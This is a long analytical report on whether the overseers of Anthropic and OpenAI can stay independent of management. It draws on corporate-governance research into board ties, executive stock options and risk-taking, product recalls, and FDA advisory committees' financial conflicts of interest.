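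Consulting a company's executives on new trustees can make a board of trustees more lenient without changing any trustee's mind. Suppose the trustees are considering ten candidates. The strictest would stop a release at a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the next at 0.2%, and so on up to 1%, for an average of 0.55%. If executives raise doubts about the two strictest and the trustees drop them, the average rises to 0.65%. The trustee they choose may still be sincere and owe the company nothing.

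Altman sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take part in choosing its other members, whereas no Anthropic executive has a vote on new trustees.

### Reappointment, briefings and spare time

Anthropic's executives cannot refuse a trustee another one-year term, but the other trustees can. If they tire of arguing with a trustee who keeps asking for outside reviews they think unnecessary, that trustee could lose their seat within a year.

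Long service can also weaken oversight. Coles and colleagues quote Nell Minow, an expert on corporate boards, who said that pressing a chief executive for answers "gets harder the longer they're on a board". Shah has served since 2023, while the other three trustees joined in 2025 or 2026. The newer trustees have had less time to make friends at the company, but they probably depend more on its briefings.

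An accurate briefing can still narrow an overseer's judgment. If managers ask how to make a new model safe enough to release in March, the trustees may spend the meeting on safeguards and never discuss whether March is too early. Trustees also have a reason to stay on good terms with the staff who brief them, because a worried engineer is more likely to mention a problem to them if they seem friendly.

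The trustees also advise the people they oversee. When Ben Bernanke joined, Daniela Amodei said in Anthropic's announcement that "his judgment will make us better" at anticipating AI's effects on workers. It may well do so, but a trustee who helped shape a plan will find it awkward to oppose it later, for the same reason that OpenAI's directors may struggle to overrule decisions they approved on its other board.

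Part-time overseers have little time to form their own views. If each of Anthropic's four trustees worked two days a month, together they would work 96 days a year, less than half of one employee's working year. Most of that time could go on reading what the company sends them. The OpenAI Foundation's outside directors also have other careers, and most must keep up with two boards.

An outside career also offers some protection, because trustees like Shah and Stubbs do not depend on the Trust for their living or professional identity. A full-time trustee would know more about the company but might find it much harder to resign.

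### Friendship and standing

Stock exchanges judge directors' independence mainly by money and family ties. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, also considered directors' social ties to the chief executive. They found that 87% of boards were independent by the usual test, but only 62% were when social ties were counted too. The socially independent boards paid chief executives less and tied both pay and dismissal more closely to results. Friendship may not have caused the difference, since a powerful chief executive might obtain both friendly directors and high pay.

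Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, came closer to isolating the cause. They studied 2,083 large American companies between 2000 and 2007, looking for directors who had worked or studied with the chief executive elsewhere, or who belonged to the same clubs or charities. Companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint new directors with such ties.

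A director's death or retirement usually has little to do with how well the company is doing, so it works somewhat like an experiment. The company's value rose when a director with ties to the chief executive died or retired, a significantly better result than when the departing director had no such ties. Companies with many of these ties also bought other companies more often. On average, their bids destroyed $473 million of shareholder value, $354 million more than other companies' bids.

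The harm was concentrated in companies with weak shareholder rights, which suggests that another check can make up for a friendly board. Anthropic and OpenAI have deliberately limited outside shareholders' power. That may protect the mission from investors, but it also makes investors less able to correct a board that has grown too close to its chief executive.

Some overseers at these companies have close ties to the executives they oversee. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the chair of its board is Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Outside directors who doubt him must raise the matter at a meeting she runs. Paul Christiano, one of the Trust's first trustees, had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's future founders. Fracassi and Tate would have counted that as a tie to Dario Amodei, though the same career is why Christiano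 understands the technology.

The legal scholar James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) argues that financial regulators were more easily persuaded by people they knew, people they saw as similar to themselves, and people of higher standing. Such influences matter most when an issue is too complicated to settle on the merits. Regulators could therefore adopt the banks' view of the world before the 2008 crisis without taking a bribe or hoping for a job. Kwak's account is plausible, but it is hard to measure how much of the regulators' leniency came from culture and how much from an honest belief in free markets.

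The difference in standing is smaller at Anthropic. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs belonged to a team that won the Breakthrough Prize, a major science award, for finding that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Neither needs an AI company to make him feel important. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", according to Kahn. But he did that in astrophysics, where he could check the evidence himself. When Anthropic's researchers explain a safety test, the trustees are learning from people who know more about the subject than they do.

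Access can also make an overseer cautious about objecting. A seat on either body offers a rare chance to learn about unreleased models and to influence a technology that may change the world. An overseer who resigns in protest, or loses the seat after a quarrel, gives that up. To keep the seat, an overseer may save their influence for a more important argument, and then do the same the next time. This can affect the most public-spirited overseers more, because they value the influence most.

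### The belief that a safe company must stay ahead

An overseer who thinks the world is safer when their company leads will see every delay as making the world less safe. Dario Amodei defended a version of this belief in October 2026, when the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of acting against its stated concern for safety. Amodei described the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. In his reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that this works far better if the company doing it is "at the frontier".

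The belief could be true. Amodei listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for California's AI safety law and strict safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. A company with weak models would have had less influence over the law and less to show its competitors.

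But fear of a reckless competitor could lead a trustee with no shares to accept almost as much risk as shareholders would. In the earlier example, this fear raised the risk a director would accept to 2.1%, close to the shareholders' 3%.

The argument also applies at almost any level of danger, as long as a less careful competitor exists. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* complains that Anthropic had promised to push for a pause if the evidence called for one, but did not make clear how it would decide to halt. Amodei's pause on releases in November partly answers this by showing that he does not always put staying ahead first. Overseers could still ask him what evidence would persuade him that leading was making the industry less safe.

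The Foundation's directors can also believe that OpenAI must lead, and the mission-only rule would let them act on that belief. If the overseers of both companies think their own must lead, progress at either company gives the other a reason to hurry, even if none of the overseers own shares.

### What the Trust says in public

Anthropic says the Trust has "provided impartial oversight" since early in the company's history. In its prospectus, where a misleading statement could lead to lawsuits, the company wrote more cautiously that the Trust "is intended to operate as an independent body".

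The trustees have spoken mostly on friendly occasions. When Richard Fontaine joined, Shah said in Anthropic's announcement that his experience would "help guide Anthropic through the complex challenges" of powerful AI. Shah's politeness is weak evidence of capture, since few people criticise a company in its own welcome announcement. But an overseer can begin with public disagreement, as Christiano did when he joined the Foundation's board with a warning about the whole industry, including OpenAI.

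The Trust has a better opportunity in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, published in October 2026. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei claims significant progress but writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report then gives twelve pages of the company's assessment of itself and closes with two pages of commentary from the Trust.

A two-page commentary is long enough to state a disagreement, but Anthropic chose the terms of the discussion. It defines success under five headings, and none covers how fast the company should develop its own models. One goal is for democracies to "hold the lead in AI", so Anthropic's definition of public benefit already includes part of the case for staying ahead. A commentary that questioned the headings would be better evidence of independence than one that graded the company's progress under them.

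### The case for closeness

Overseers need some distance from management to protect their judgment, but with too much they know too little about the company. Fracassi and Tate discuss the theory that chief executives share more information with directors they trust, and so get better advice from a friendly board. They also cite studies in which venture capitalists and fund managers benefited from information they got through personal networks. In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors knew what they did about Altman largely because two executives close to him confided in them.

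In Fracassi and Tate's data, directors' ties to the chief executive did more harm than good on average. But the companies in their sample publish audited accounts, and a director with no friends in management can learn a lot from those. Information about an unreleased AI model is much harder to get from outside the company, so ties to management may help an AI company's overseers more than they help the average director.

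Loyal directors can also make a chief executive more willing to take risks. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that co-opted boards promote innovation because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. The same security could help a chief executive who wants to give up revenue for safety. Amodei's pause was presumably easier with a board that trusted him. But a captured board supports caution only as long as the chief executive does.

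The best defence of the trustees is that Anthropic wanted people who shared its mission. If a trustee believed before joining that careful companies should build advanced AI, their later agreement with Anthropic is not a sign that the company changed their mind. Trustees who share this belief are unlikely to notice if it is wrong. But if they care about the mission, they should object when the company departs from it, which merely loyal trustees would not do.

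### Telling agreement from capture

An overseer's silence is at first very weak evidence of capture. Suppose an independent overseer would object to one proposal in 20, and a captured overseer would never object. The independent overseer would still have a 60% chance of raising no objection to the first ten proposals (0.95 to the tenth power). After 60 proposals that chance is below 5%, and silence begins to look suspicious. Anthropic produces a Risk Report every three to six months, so 60 of them would take 15 to 30 years.

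Outsiders therefore need to look at more than vetoes. Some acts would be informative even if they happened only once or twice.

| Occasion | More likely with honest agreement | More likely with capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executives dislike a candidate for overseer | Overseers sometimes appoint the candidate anyway | Overseers always find someone else |
| The company weakens a safety promise | Overseers object, or explain what changed their minds | Overseers' views change along with the company's |
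| Overseers can order an outside review | They sometimes choose a known critic | They order none, or accept whomever the company suggests |
| A model reaches a limit that overseers set earlier | They enforce the limit or publish reasons for moving it | They move the limit quietly |

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped the promise to keep risks acceptably low whatever competitors did. A trustee could have supported the change in good faith, but trustees who relied on the old promise when they joined should be able to explain what persuaded them to give it up.

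OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a somewhat better public record. According to Zico Kolter, it made two formal requests for delay, which a captured committee would be unlikely to do unless the delays were too short for managers to mind.

The Trust could provide similar evidence without revealing anything about a model. It could disclose how many times executives have advised against a candidate for trustee or director, and how many of those candidates it appointed anyway.

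## Share ownership by directors and executives and corporate risk-taking: the research

Since at least the 1980s, economists have studied how shares and options affect the risks chief executives take. Most of the risks they measured fall on shareholders. Several newer studies instead count faulty products and injured workers, which are closer to the harm an AI company might do to the public.

### Delta and vega

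Much of this research relies on two measures of a person's stake. Delta is the amount the person gains when the share price rises by 1%. Vega is the amount they gain when the price's volatility, its typical swing over a year, rises by one percentage point, for example from 40% to 41%.

Suppose a director owns 1,000 shares worth $100 each and options to buy another 1,000 at $100 in five years. A 1% rise in the share price adds $1,000 to the value of the shares. The shares have no vega, which counts only options. If the share price typically swings by 40% a year (its volatility) and the interest rate is 4%, the Black–Scholes formula values the options at about $41,200. A 1% rise in the share price adds about $750 to the options' value, and a rise in volatility of one percentage point adds about $710. The director's delta is therefore about $1,750 and their vega about $710.

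Options gain value from volatility because their holder benefits from large rises in the share price but does not bear large falls. Shares can also gain from volatility, as in the heavily indebted company that Jensen and Meckling described, but vega does not measure this. *Managerial Incentives to Increase Risk Provided by Debt, Stock, and Options* (2017) proposes a broader measure that includes managers' shares and the company debt they hold, and finds that it explains their choices better than vega does.

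### Why a large holding can make someone cautious

In the example of the $1,000 billion company, shareholders gain on average from a release if the risk of disaster is below 3%. But few people care only about the average when their own money is at stake. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) illustrates the theory with a hypothetical manager who has a third of their wealth in the company and would refuse a coin toss that might halve their wealth, however large the prize.

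If that manager owned plain shares in the AI company, they would accept a risk of only about 2%. If 90% of their wealth were in the company, they would accept only about 0.3%, which is almost as strict as society's threshold of 0.27%. A personal stake can therefore lead a risk-averse person to protect everyone, even if they only mean to protect their own wealth. The effect is probably weaker for a founder with $20 billion in shares, who could lose 90% of it and still have $2 billion.

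Options can encourage or discourage risk-taking, because they reward volatility but also tie more of a person's wealth to the share price. In the illustration by Gormley and colleagues, the manager preferred a more volatile company when holding options than when holding shares. Other assumptions can reverse this result, particularly if the share price is already far above the price at which the manager can buy.

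Chief Executive's *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* describes a study in which options that had gained a lot of value on paper seemed to make chief executives much more cautious, presumably because they had a fortune to protect. *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking* (2019) finds that spending on research rises with vega (the sensitivity of the options' value to share price volatility) at low and moderate levels, but that the relationship weakens as vega grows.

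### Directors' shares and the value of the company

The best-known study of directors' shareholdings examines company value rather than risk. *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) compared the percentage of shares owned by the boards of 371 of the largest American industrial companies in 1980 with each company's Tobin's Q, which is its market value divided by the cost of replacing its physical assets. The average Q in the sample was 0.85.

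Q rose by 0.062 for each percentage point of the company's shares the board owned, up to 5%. Between 5% and 25%, it fell by 0.016 per point, enough over that range to cancel the earlier gain. Above 25%, it rose again by 0.008 per point.

Morck and colleagues suggested that owning more shares gives directors more reason to raise the company's value, but that large holdings often come with what they called entrenchment. Directors with large holdings are often founders, have served for a long time or have enough votes to ignore everyone else, so they can pursue projects that investors dislike. Morck and colleagues also found that older companies were worth less when a member of the founding family ran them.

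Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general vote but own only about 9% of the company, so they could become entrenched without a financial stake that matches their control. Shareholders would normally see this as a weakness. It could help or hurt safety, because entrenched founders can hold back a profitable model as easily as they can ignore a warning.

The study has well-known problems. Its ownership data come from a single year, and the turning points of 5% and 25% were chosen partly because they fitted the data best. Companies differ in lasting ways that affect both their value and how much their managers own, which could create a link between the two even if neither caused the other. Q measures only what investors would pay, so it leaves out harm the company does to others.

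### Whether options cause risk-taking

Companies in risky businesses may give their executives more options, which makes it hard to tell whether options cause risk-taking. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006), in *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*, tried to separate the two directions of causation statistically. Chief executives whose pay had a higher vega spent relatively more on research and less on plant and equipment, concentrated on fewer lines of business, and borrowed more. But riskier policies also led boards to choose pay with a higher vega and a lower delta.

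Such estimates depend on assumptions about which factors affect pay but not risk, or risk but not pay. Later researchers looked for outside events that changed either pay or risk.

Low (2009), in *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation*, studied the effect of a change in Delaware in the mid-1990s that made hostile takeovers harder. Before the change, managers who were too cautious risked being replaced after a takeover. Once their jobs were safer, managers cut their companies' risk by 6%. The reduction was concentrated in companies whose chief executives had little vega, meaning that their wealth depended little on the volatility of the company's stock. In an earlier version of the study, Low put the reduction for that group at more than 10%.

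The reduction also cost shareholders money, and boards responded by giving managers stronger incentives. Most researchers in this field assume that executives take too few risks, because an executive who loses a job and most of their savings when a company fails suffers more than an investor who also owns shares in a hundred other companies. Stock options are meant to correct this. An AI company has much less need of them for this purpose if its shareholders would already accept ten times as much risk as society would.

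Gormley and colleagues had the most convincing design. The US government occasionally adds chemicals to its list of substances that cause cancer. A company whose workers have already handled a newly listed chemical suddenly faces lawsuits and new regulation that could cost it about 5% of its assets. The researchers found 143 companies in industries where at least 5% of workers had been exposed to such a chemical, and compared them with 341 similar companies that had not used any.

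The variance of the exposed companies' share prices, which is the square of their volatility, rose by about 60%. The increase was 1.5 times as large where the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher. Chief executives with higher vega also did less to protect their companies. They cut debt and risky research less, saved less cash, and were less likely to diversify by buying unrelated businesses.

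The executives had received their options before anyone expected the listing, so the new danger could not have caused the high vega. Bolder people might still have held more options, but the results held after checks for this, including controls for each manager's fixed characteristics. The researchers knew only which industries were exposed to the chemical, so some of the 143 companies may not have used it, which would make the true effect larger than the one they measured.

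Boards also responded to the danger by immediately cutting the vega and delta of new pay, and chief executives cashed in over $1 million more in options than their counterparts elsewhere. But old holdings change slowly, and three years later, shares and options from before the listing still supplied almost half of the chief executives' vega. A board that discovers a new danger will therefore spend years working with executives whose incentives were partly designed for earlier risks.

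The researchers tracked how executives protected the company from the consequences of the exposure, but not whether they protected the workers. An AI company that learned its model was dangerous could do the equivalent by saving cash for lawsuits, which would please investors without making the model safer.

A change in accounting rules gave economists another test, with less consistent results. From December 2005, American companies had to record employee stock options as an expense, and many granted fewer. If options cause risk-taking, these companies should have become more cautious. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock options and managerial incentives for risk taking*, found little sign of greater caution in the companies' investment or borrowing.

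Other researchers studied the same change and disagreed. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* estimates that total risk fell by 8% at the companies most affected, which closed risky lines of business and moved into safer ones. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* (Bakke and colleagues, 2016) examines oil and gas producers, which can protect themselves against falling prices with contracts called hedges. Producers that had paid their chief executives in options hedged much more after the change than similar producers that had not.

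The accounting change is a weak experiment because companies had known about it for years, and more than a hundred had begun counting options as an expense as early as 2002. Many also replaced the options with shares, so executives' wealth still depended on the company. Hedging is perhaps the cleanest outcome to study, because a manager can change it within months, while a company's investments reflect decisions from years before.

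The effect of options also depends on the kind of risk. Armstrong and Vashishtha (2012), in *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value*, found that higher vega led chief executives to take more market-wide risk but no more risk specific to their own company. Executives can offset market risk with other investments, but not company-specific risk. The risk of an accident with one company's model is mostly company-specific, so options may encourage it less than their effect on total risk suggests.

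Mays Business School's *Balancing Act* (2025) describes research, covering more than 16,000 company-years, on how boards combine vega with the time executives must wait before they own their shares and options. In a sample of American companies from 1992 to 2019, Wang, Rajwani and Benischke (2026) found that boards also consider the chief executive's personality when setting these incentives. If boards choose pay to suit the person, a simple comparison of executives with many and few options is even weaker evidence of what options do.

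Together, the studies make it likely that options increase risk-taking, though the size of the effect is uncertain and depends on how rich the executive already is. The case that plain shares increase it is much weaker, because a risk-averse person who owns more of a company also has more to lose.

### Recalls, injuries and late warnings

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, tested whether stock options make chief executives careless about safety. They measured how much of a chief executive's pay came as options over two years, then counted the company's product recalls in the following year, including only those in the US Food and Drug Administration's two most serious classes.

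Companies that paid more in options were more likely to have a recall. Raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability by 35%, according to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). If that is a relative increase, a 10% chance of a recall would rise to 13.5%. The effect was weaker for founders and longer-serving chief executives, according to NC State's summary. Dario Amodei is both, so the findings would imply a smaller effect for him even if he held many options.

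The study does not rule out that companies with hazardous products prefer to pay in options. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* examines how quickly companies recalled faulty medical devices. Companies whose chief executives owned larger stakes were slower, and the difference was greatest for the most dangerous faults. This is the most troubling result for people who want overseers to own shares, because it concerns shares rather than options.

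It is also puzzling, because slower recalls led to larger falls in the share price, especially after serious faults. A chief executive who owned many shares should have wanted to act early. Perhaps these executives hoped that the fault would turn out to be minor, much as Mayraz's "farmers", who were paid more if prices were high, predicted high prices. Or they may have preferred a possible large loss later to a certain loss now. An AI company faces a similar choice when it learns that a model already on sale is more dangerous than it appeared in testing.

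In *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) compared the vega of chief executives at 1,916 American companies between 2000 and 2018 with the penalties that federal agencies imposed for unsafe workplaces and breaches of labour law. The average company had 0.4 violations a year. Companies where vega was one standard deviation higher had 6.7% more violations and 5.5% higher penalties.

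These effects are small, amounting to one extra violation per company every 37 years and about $8,000 a year in extra penalties. But they are averages over ordinary businesses, most of which cannot do catastrophic damage, and regulators don't catch every violation.

Chircop and colleagues also examined how the harm came about, and found that companies with high-vega chief executives spent less on things such as safety and gave their employees more work. Violations fell after the 2005 accounting change reduced the use of options, which supports the idea that the options were partly responsible. Companies with more violations were also more profitable. If the penalties cost less than the savings, shareholders have little reason to object, and owning shares would not make directors object either.

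The link between vega and violations was weaker when the company's directors were less busy with other work. This suggests that attention from people who do not run the company can offset some of an executive's incentive to take risks. Disinterested overseers could provide that attention, but those with other careers may have less time for it.

Executives can feel pressure from the share price even if they hold no options. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that just met or narrowly beat investors' profit forecasts than at companies that missed or easily beat them. Ozel told ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, that investors punish companies that miss a forecast. The companies that just met or narrowly beat theirs seem to have cut spending on things like safety training and pushed their staff harder. Anthropic has faced such forecasts since it listed, and OpenAI Group faces a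 milder form of them whenever it raises money.

The wider evidence on corporate responsibility is mixed. Chircop and colleagues cite a study by Bouslah and others in which vega was associated with irresponsible behaviour before 2007 but not afterwards, possibly because executives' pay had begun to attract more public attention. Such studies rely on ratings by analysts, who must judge what counts as irresponsible. Official penalties and recall dates are narrower measures but much harder to dispute.

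### The dispute over bankers before 2008

Owning shares does not seem to have made executives careful at the banks that failed in the financial crisis. Richard Fuld, the head of Lehman Brothers, reputedly lost $1 billion on its shares.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined whether banks' performance in the crisis was related to their chief executives' incentives before it. Banks whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders did no better, and there was some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid more in options or cash bonuses did no worse than others. The chief executives did not sell shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they lost very large sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz wrote that "Bank CEO incentives cannot be blamed for the credit crisis" (quoted in Bhagat and Bolton, 2011).

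In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) challenged the idea that failure had ruined the executives of Lehman and Bear Stearns by adding up what the top five at each firm had taken out of their companies since 2000. The Baseline Scenario's *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009) gives the totals as $491 million in cash bonuses and $1,966 million from selling shares, an average of about $246 million per executive. On this view, Fuld could lose a billion dollars on paper and still end the decade extremely rich. In *Bankers had cashed in before the music stopped*, Bebchuk and his co-authors concluded that the executives were "richly rewarded" for leading their banks during those years.

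Both accounts can be true, because they cover different periods and answer different questions. The chief executives did not see the crash coming and kept too many shares. They had also been selling shares for years, so a crash could no longer erase all their gains from the boom. Bebchuk and his co-authors claimed only that the executives' losses did not rule out pay as a cause of the risk-taking. They studied only two banks, both of which collapsed, so they could not compare the executives with those of banks that survived.

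In the AI example, suppose the founder can sell half their shares after the release but before anyone discovers the danger, at a price that doesn't reflect it. The founder would then lose only half as much from an accident, and would gain on average from releasing at any risk below 6% instead of 3%. Rules that make executives hold shares for a long time can bring the threshold back to 3%, but no lower.

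A bank's shareholders can gain from risky lending at the expense of its creditors and the taxpayer, so a chief executive who served shareholders faithfully might have taken more risk. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's finding about shareholders' interests fits that explanation, but it also fits bad luck, since decisions that looked good for shareholders in 2006 could still have turned out badly.

### What outside directors' shares do

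Nearly all of this evidence concerns chief executives, who run the company every day and receive much of their pay in shares and options. An outside director can usually only approve or refuse what the chief executive proposes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Increase a Company’s Risk Taking* acknowledges that researchers have studied outside directors' options much less than chief executives'.

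Morck and colleagues estimated the relationship between share ownership and Tobin's Q separately for a company's two top officers and for the rest of the board, who were mainly outsiders. In both groups, Q rose by about 0.04 for each percentage point of ownership up to 5%, then fell. They took this as a sign that outside directors respond to money much as executives do, and can also become entrenched. These estimates were less certain than those for the whole board, and each initial rise only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance.

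Their outside directors also owned far more than a modern director is likely to. The median for the group was just under 1% of the company, which at Anthropic's offer price would be nearly $15 billion. A director with $800,000 in shares owns about 0.00005%. Comparing 1% and 5% stakes can't show whether a holding as small as $800,000 would affect a vote.

Lim and McCann (2014) argued in *Performance Feedback and Firm Risk Taking* that the effect of options on executives and outside directors depends partly on the company's performance. That would matter for AI companies, where the pressure to release a model is likely to be greatest just after a competitor moves ahead. An overseer's options might influence their decisions much more in a bad year than in a comfortable one.

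The stakes in AI companies vary widely in size, as the table shows. The second row gives the spread among the chief executives in Gormley and colleagues' study, and the last row uses the same Black–Scholes assumptions as the earlier estimate of the OpenAI Foundation's warrant.

| Holding | Delta | Vega |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside director with $800,000 in shares | $8,000 | None |
| One standard deviation among chief executives | $2.2 million | $121,000 |
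| One Anthropic founder's shares at the offer price | About $200 million | None |
| OpenAI Foundation at the end of 2025 | About $1.8 billion | $0.7 to $1.9 billion |

The director's delta is about 270 times smaller than a gap between the deltas of two ordinary chief executives. If differences between chief executives produced only moderate effects, a typical outside director's shares probably produce very small ones. Friendship with the chief executive, or the wish to keep the seat, may easily outweigh $8,000. A founder's stake is about 90 times larger than the same gap, and no study includes enough such founders to show the effect of a stake that large.

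### From a person's shares to a foundation's

An extra point of volatility would have added between 0.4% and 1.1% to the value of the Foundation's holding at the end of 2025, similar to the increase of about 0.5% for the director with 1,000 shares and 1,000 options. If an institution responded to incentives as a person does, the research on options would predict that the warrant makes the Foundation somewhat more willing to take risks.

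But in these studies, chief executives are cautious mainly because they fear losing their jobs and most of their savings. If OpenAI failed, the Foundation's directors would keep their houses and pensions, and the loss would fall on people who might have received grants. The directors would surely mind, but the research gives no reason to think they would mind in the same way as an executive whose own savings were at risk.

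How cautious the Foundation should be depends on how much good it expects the last dollar of grants to do. If it expects every dollar to do as much good as the one before, it should care only about the average result, and its financial threshold stays near 3%. If the first few billion dollars would do far more good than the rest, it should be especially careful not to lose them. With nearly all its money in one company, it would then be at least as strict as the risk-averse manager who stopped at 0.3%. Diversifying would protect its most valuable grants, but the Foundation would then have less to lose from an accident.

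Cashing in early is a smaller problem for a foundation because its directors, unlike the bankers, cannot sell the shares and keep the money. But nobody resets a foundation's incentives every year. The boards in Gormley and colleagues' study reduced their executives' options as soon as a new danger appeared, while the Foundation's warrant runs until 2040 unless the two sides renegotiate it.

A foundation also has less direct control over the company than a chief executive does. It cannot cut the budget for safety tests or give engineers more work, which seems to be how the violations in Chircop and colleagues' study came about. It can only appoint directors who tolerate or forbid such cuts.

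The finding on slow medical device recalls may be the most applicable to AI companies, because it does not depend on who will eventually spend the money. Withdrawing a product means admitting that something valuable is worth less than everyone thought. People responsible for a $260 billion endowment could find that as hard to admit as people who own the shares themselves.

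## Financial ties and safety verdicts: drug advisers and pollution auditors

Committees of drug advisers make it possible to compare how people with and without a financial stake judge the same evidence. Studies of managers' shares cannot show this because they compare companies that face different dangers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug, often asks outside experts to vote on whether the drug is safe and effective enough. Some own shares in the drug's maker or have taken its money and others have no ties to the industry, but all hear the same evidence and vote on the same question at the same meeting.

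The advisers are less involved with the company than a director is, because they don't choose its managers or answer for its finances. But their votes matter to the FDA, which followed its advisers in most cases from 2010 to 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

### Votes on new drugs

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At the start of each meeting, an official reads out the members' financial ties, such as shares, consulting fees and research contracts. The researchers took the ties from the transcripts, so they missed any that members had not declared. Members and visiting consultants had a tie to an affected company in 28% of their appearances. Members stayed away because of a conflict only about 1% of the time.

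Only 23 meetings were useful for comparing individual votes. At the others, the committee was unanimous, nobody had a tie, or there was no yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. At those 23, members with any tie were 1.1 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one. Ties to the drug's own maker made no detectable difference, but members had such ties at only 11 meetings. Members with ties to a competitor were 1.2 times as likely to vote for the drug, although a rejection would often have suited the competitor. Lurie and colleagues suggested that any tie might simply reflect a favourable attitude to the industry.

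*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. It separated members whose only ties were to the drug's maker (the sponsor) from members who also had ties to its competitors. The last column of the table applies the paper's results to a drug that a member with no ties would have a 50% chance of supporting.

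| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the drug, relative to no ties | Chance of a vote for the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 times (not significant) | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 83% |

Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2016) found that committee members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks for it alone, were also more likely to vote in its favour. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* describes a later talk in which Pham-Kanter said that an advisory role or an ownership stake raised the likelihood of a favourable vote from 50% to 85%.

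Drug advisers with ties to several competing companies may be less biased because they don't depend on any one of them. If the same is true of AI, Adam D'Angelo's business, which sells access to several developers' models, is a smaller worry than the OpenAI Foundation's concentrated holding.

Lurie and colleagues found that removing the voters with financial ties would not have changed the committee's verdict at any of the 43 meetings that had such voters. But they also mention a 2005 meeting, outside their sample, about the risks of three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the tied members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market.

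Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* reports that one of six verdicts at a review of cancer drugs would have been different without the members who had needed a waiver of the conflict-of-interest rules. Both meetings drew attention partly because the financial ties seemed to matter, so they are a poor guide to how often such ties change a verdict.

A real bias can leave most verdicts unchanged if only a few committee members have it. Suppose 13 people vote, each with an even chance of supporting the drug. If a financial tie raises that chance to 60% for two of them, the chance of a majority for the drug rises from 50% to about 55%. If all 13 have the tie, it rises to 77%. The OpenAI Foundation's board is more like the committee where everyone has the tie, because all its directors are responsible for the same endowment, though the Foundation's stake is institutional and the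 advisers' ties were mostly personal.

### Bias, opinion and expertise

These studies cannot prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. The tie would still be a useful warning to somebody choosing an overseer, but making the expert give up the seat or sell the shares would not change an opinion the expert already held.

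Experts with ties may also know more, which is why *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) tries to estimate each adviser's skill and bias separately. Policy & Medicine describes a study by Cooper and Golec in which committees with tied members agreed more often with the FDA's final decision and with the stock market's predictions. But agreement with the FDA is a doubtful measure of skill, because it would make an adviser biased towards approval look skilful. When the FDA and its advisers disagreed between 2010 and 2021, the FDA was more likely to favour approval.

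Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties are linked to their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying in the drug's favour. Companies sometimes pay for supporters to travel to the meetings, so the difference partly reflects who attends. Staff who own shares in an AI company and explain its safety tests to overseers are in a similar position to these speakers.

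The FDA's rules on advisers' financial interests are much stricter than a stock exchange's rules on directors' financial interests. Federal law generally bars advisers from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of their spouses and children, unless the FDA grants a waiver. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes a member who needed a waiver in January 2025 because they owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. A director of an AI company could own many times that amount and still count as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

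Strict rules for advisory committees achieve little if nobody consults the committees. In the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a researcher said that "pretty much all the meetings have been canceled" under the current administration.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

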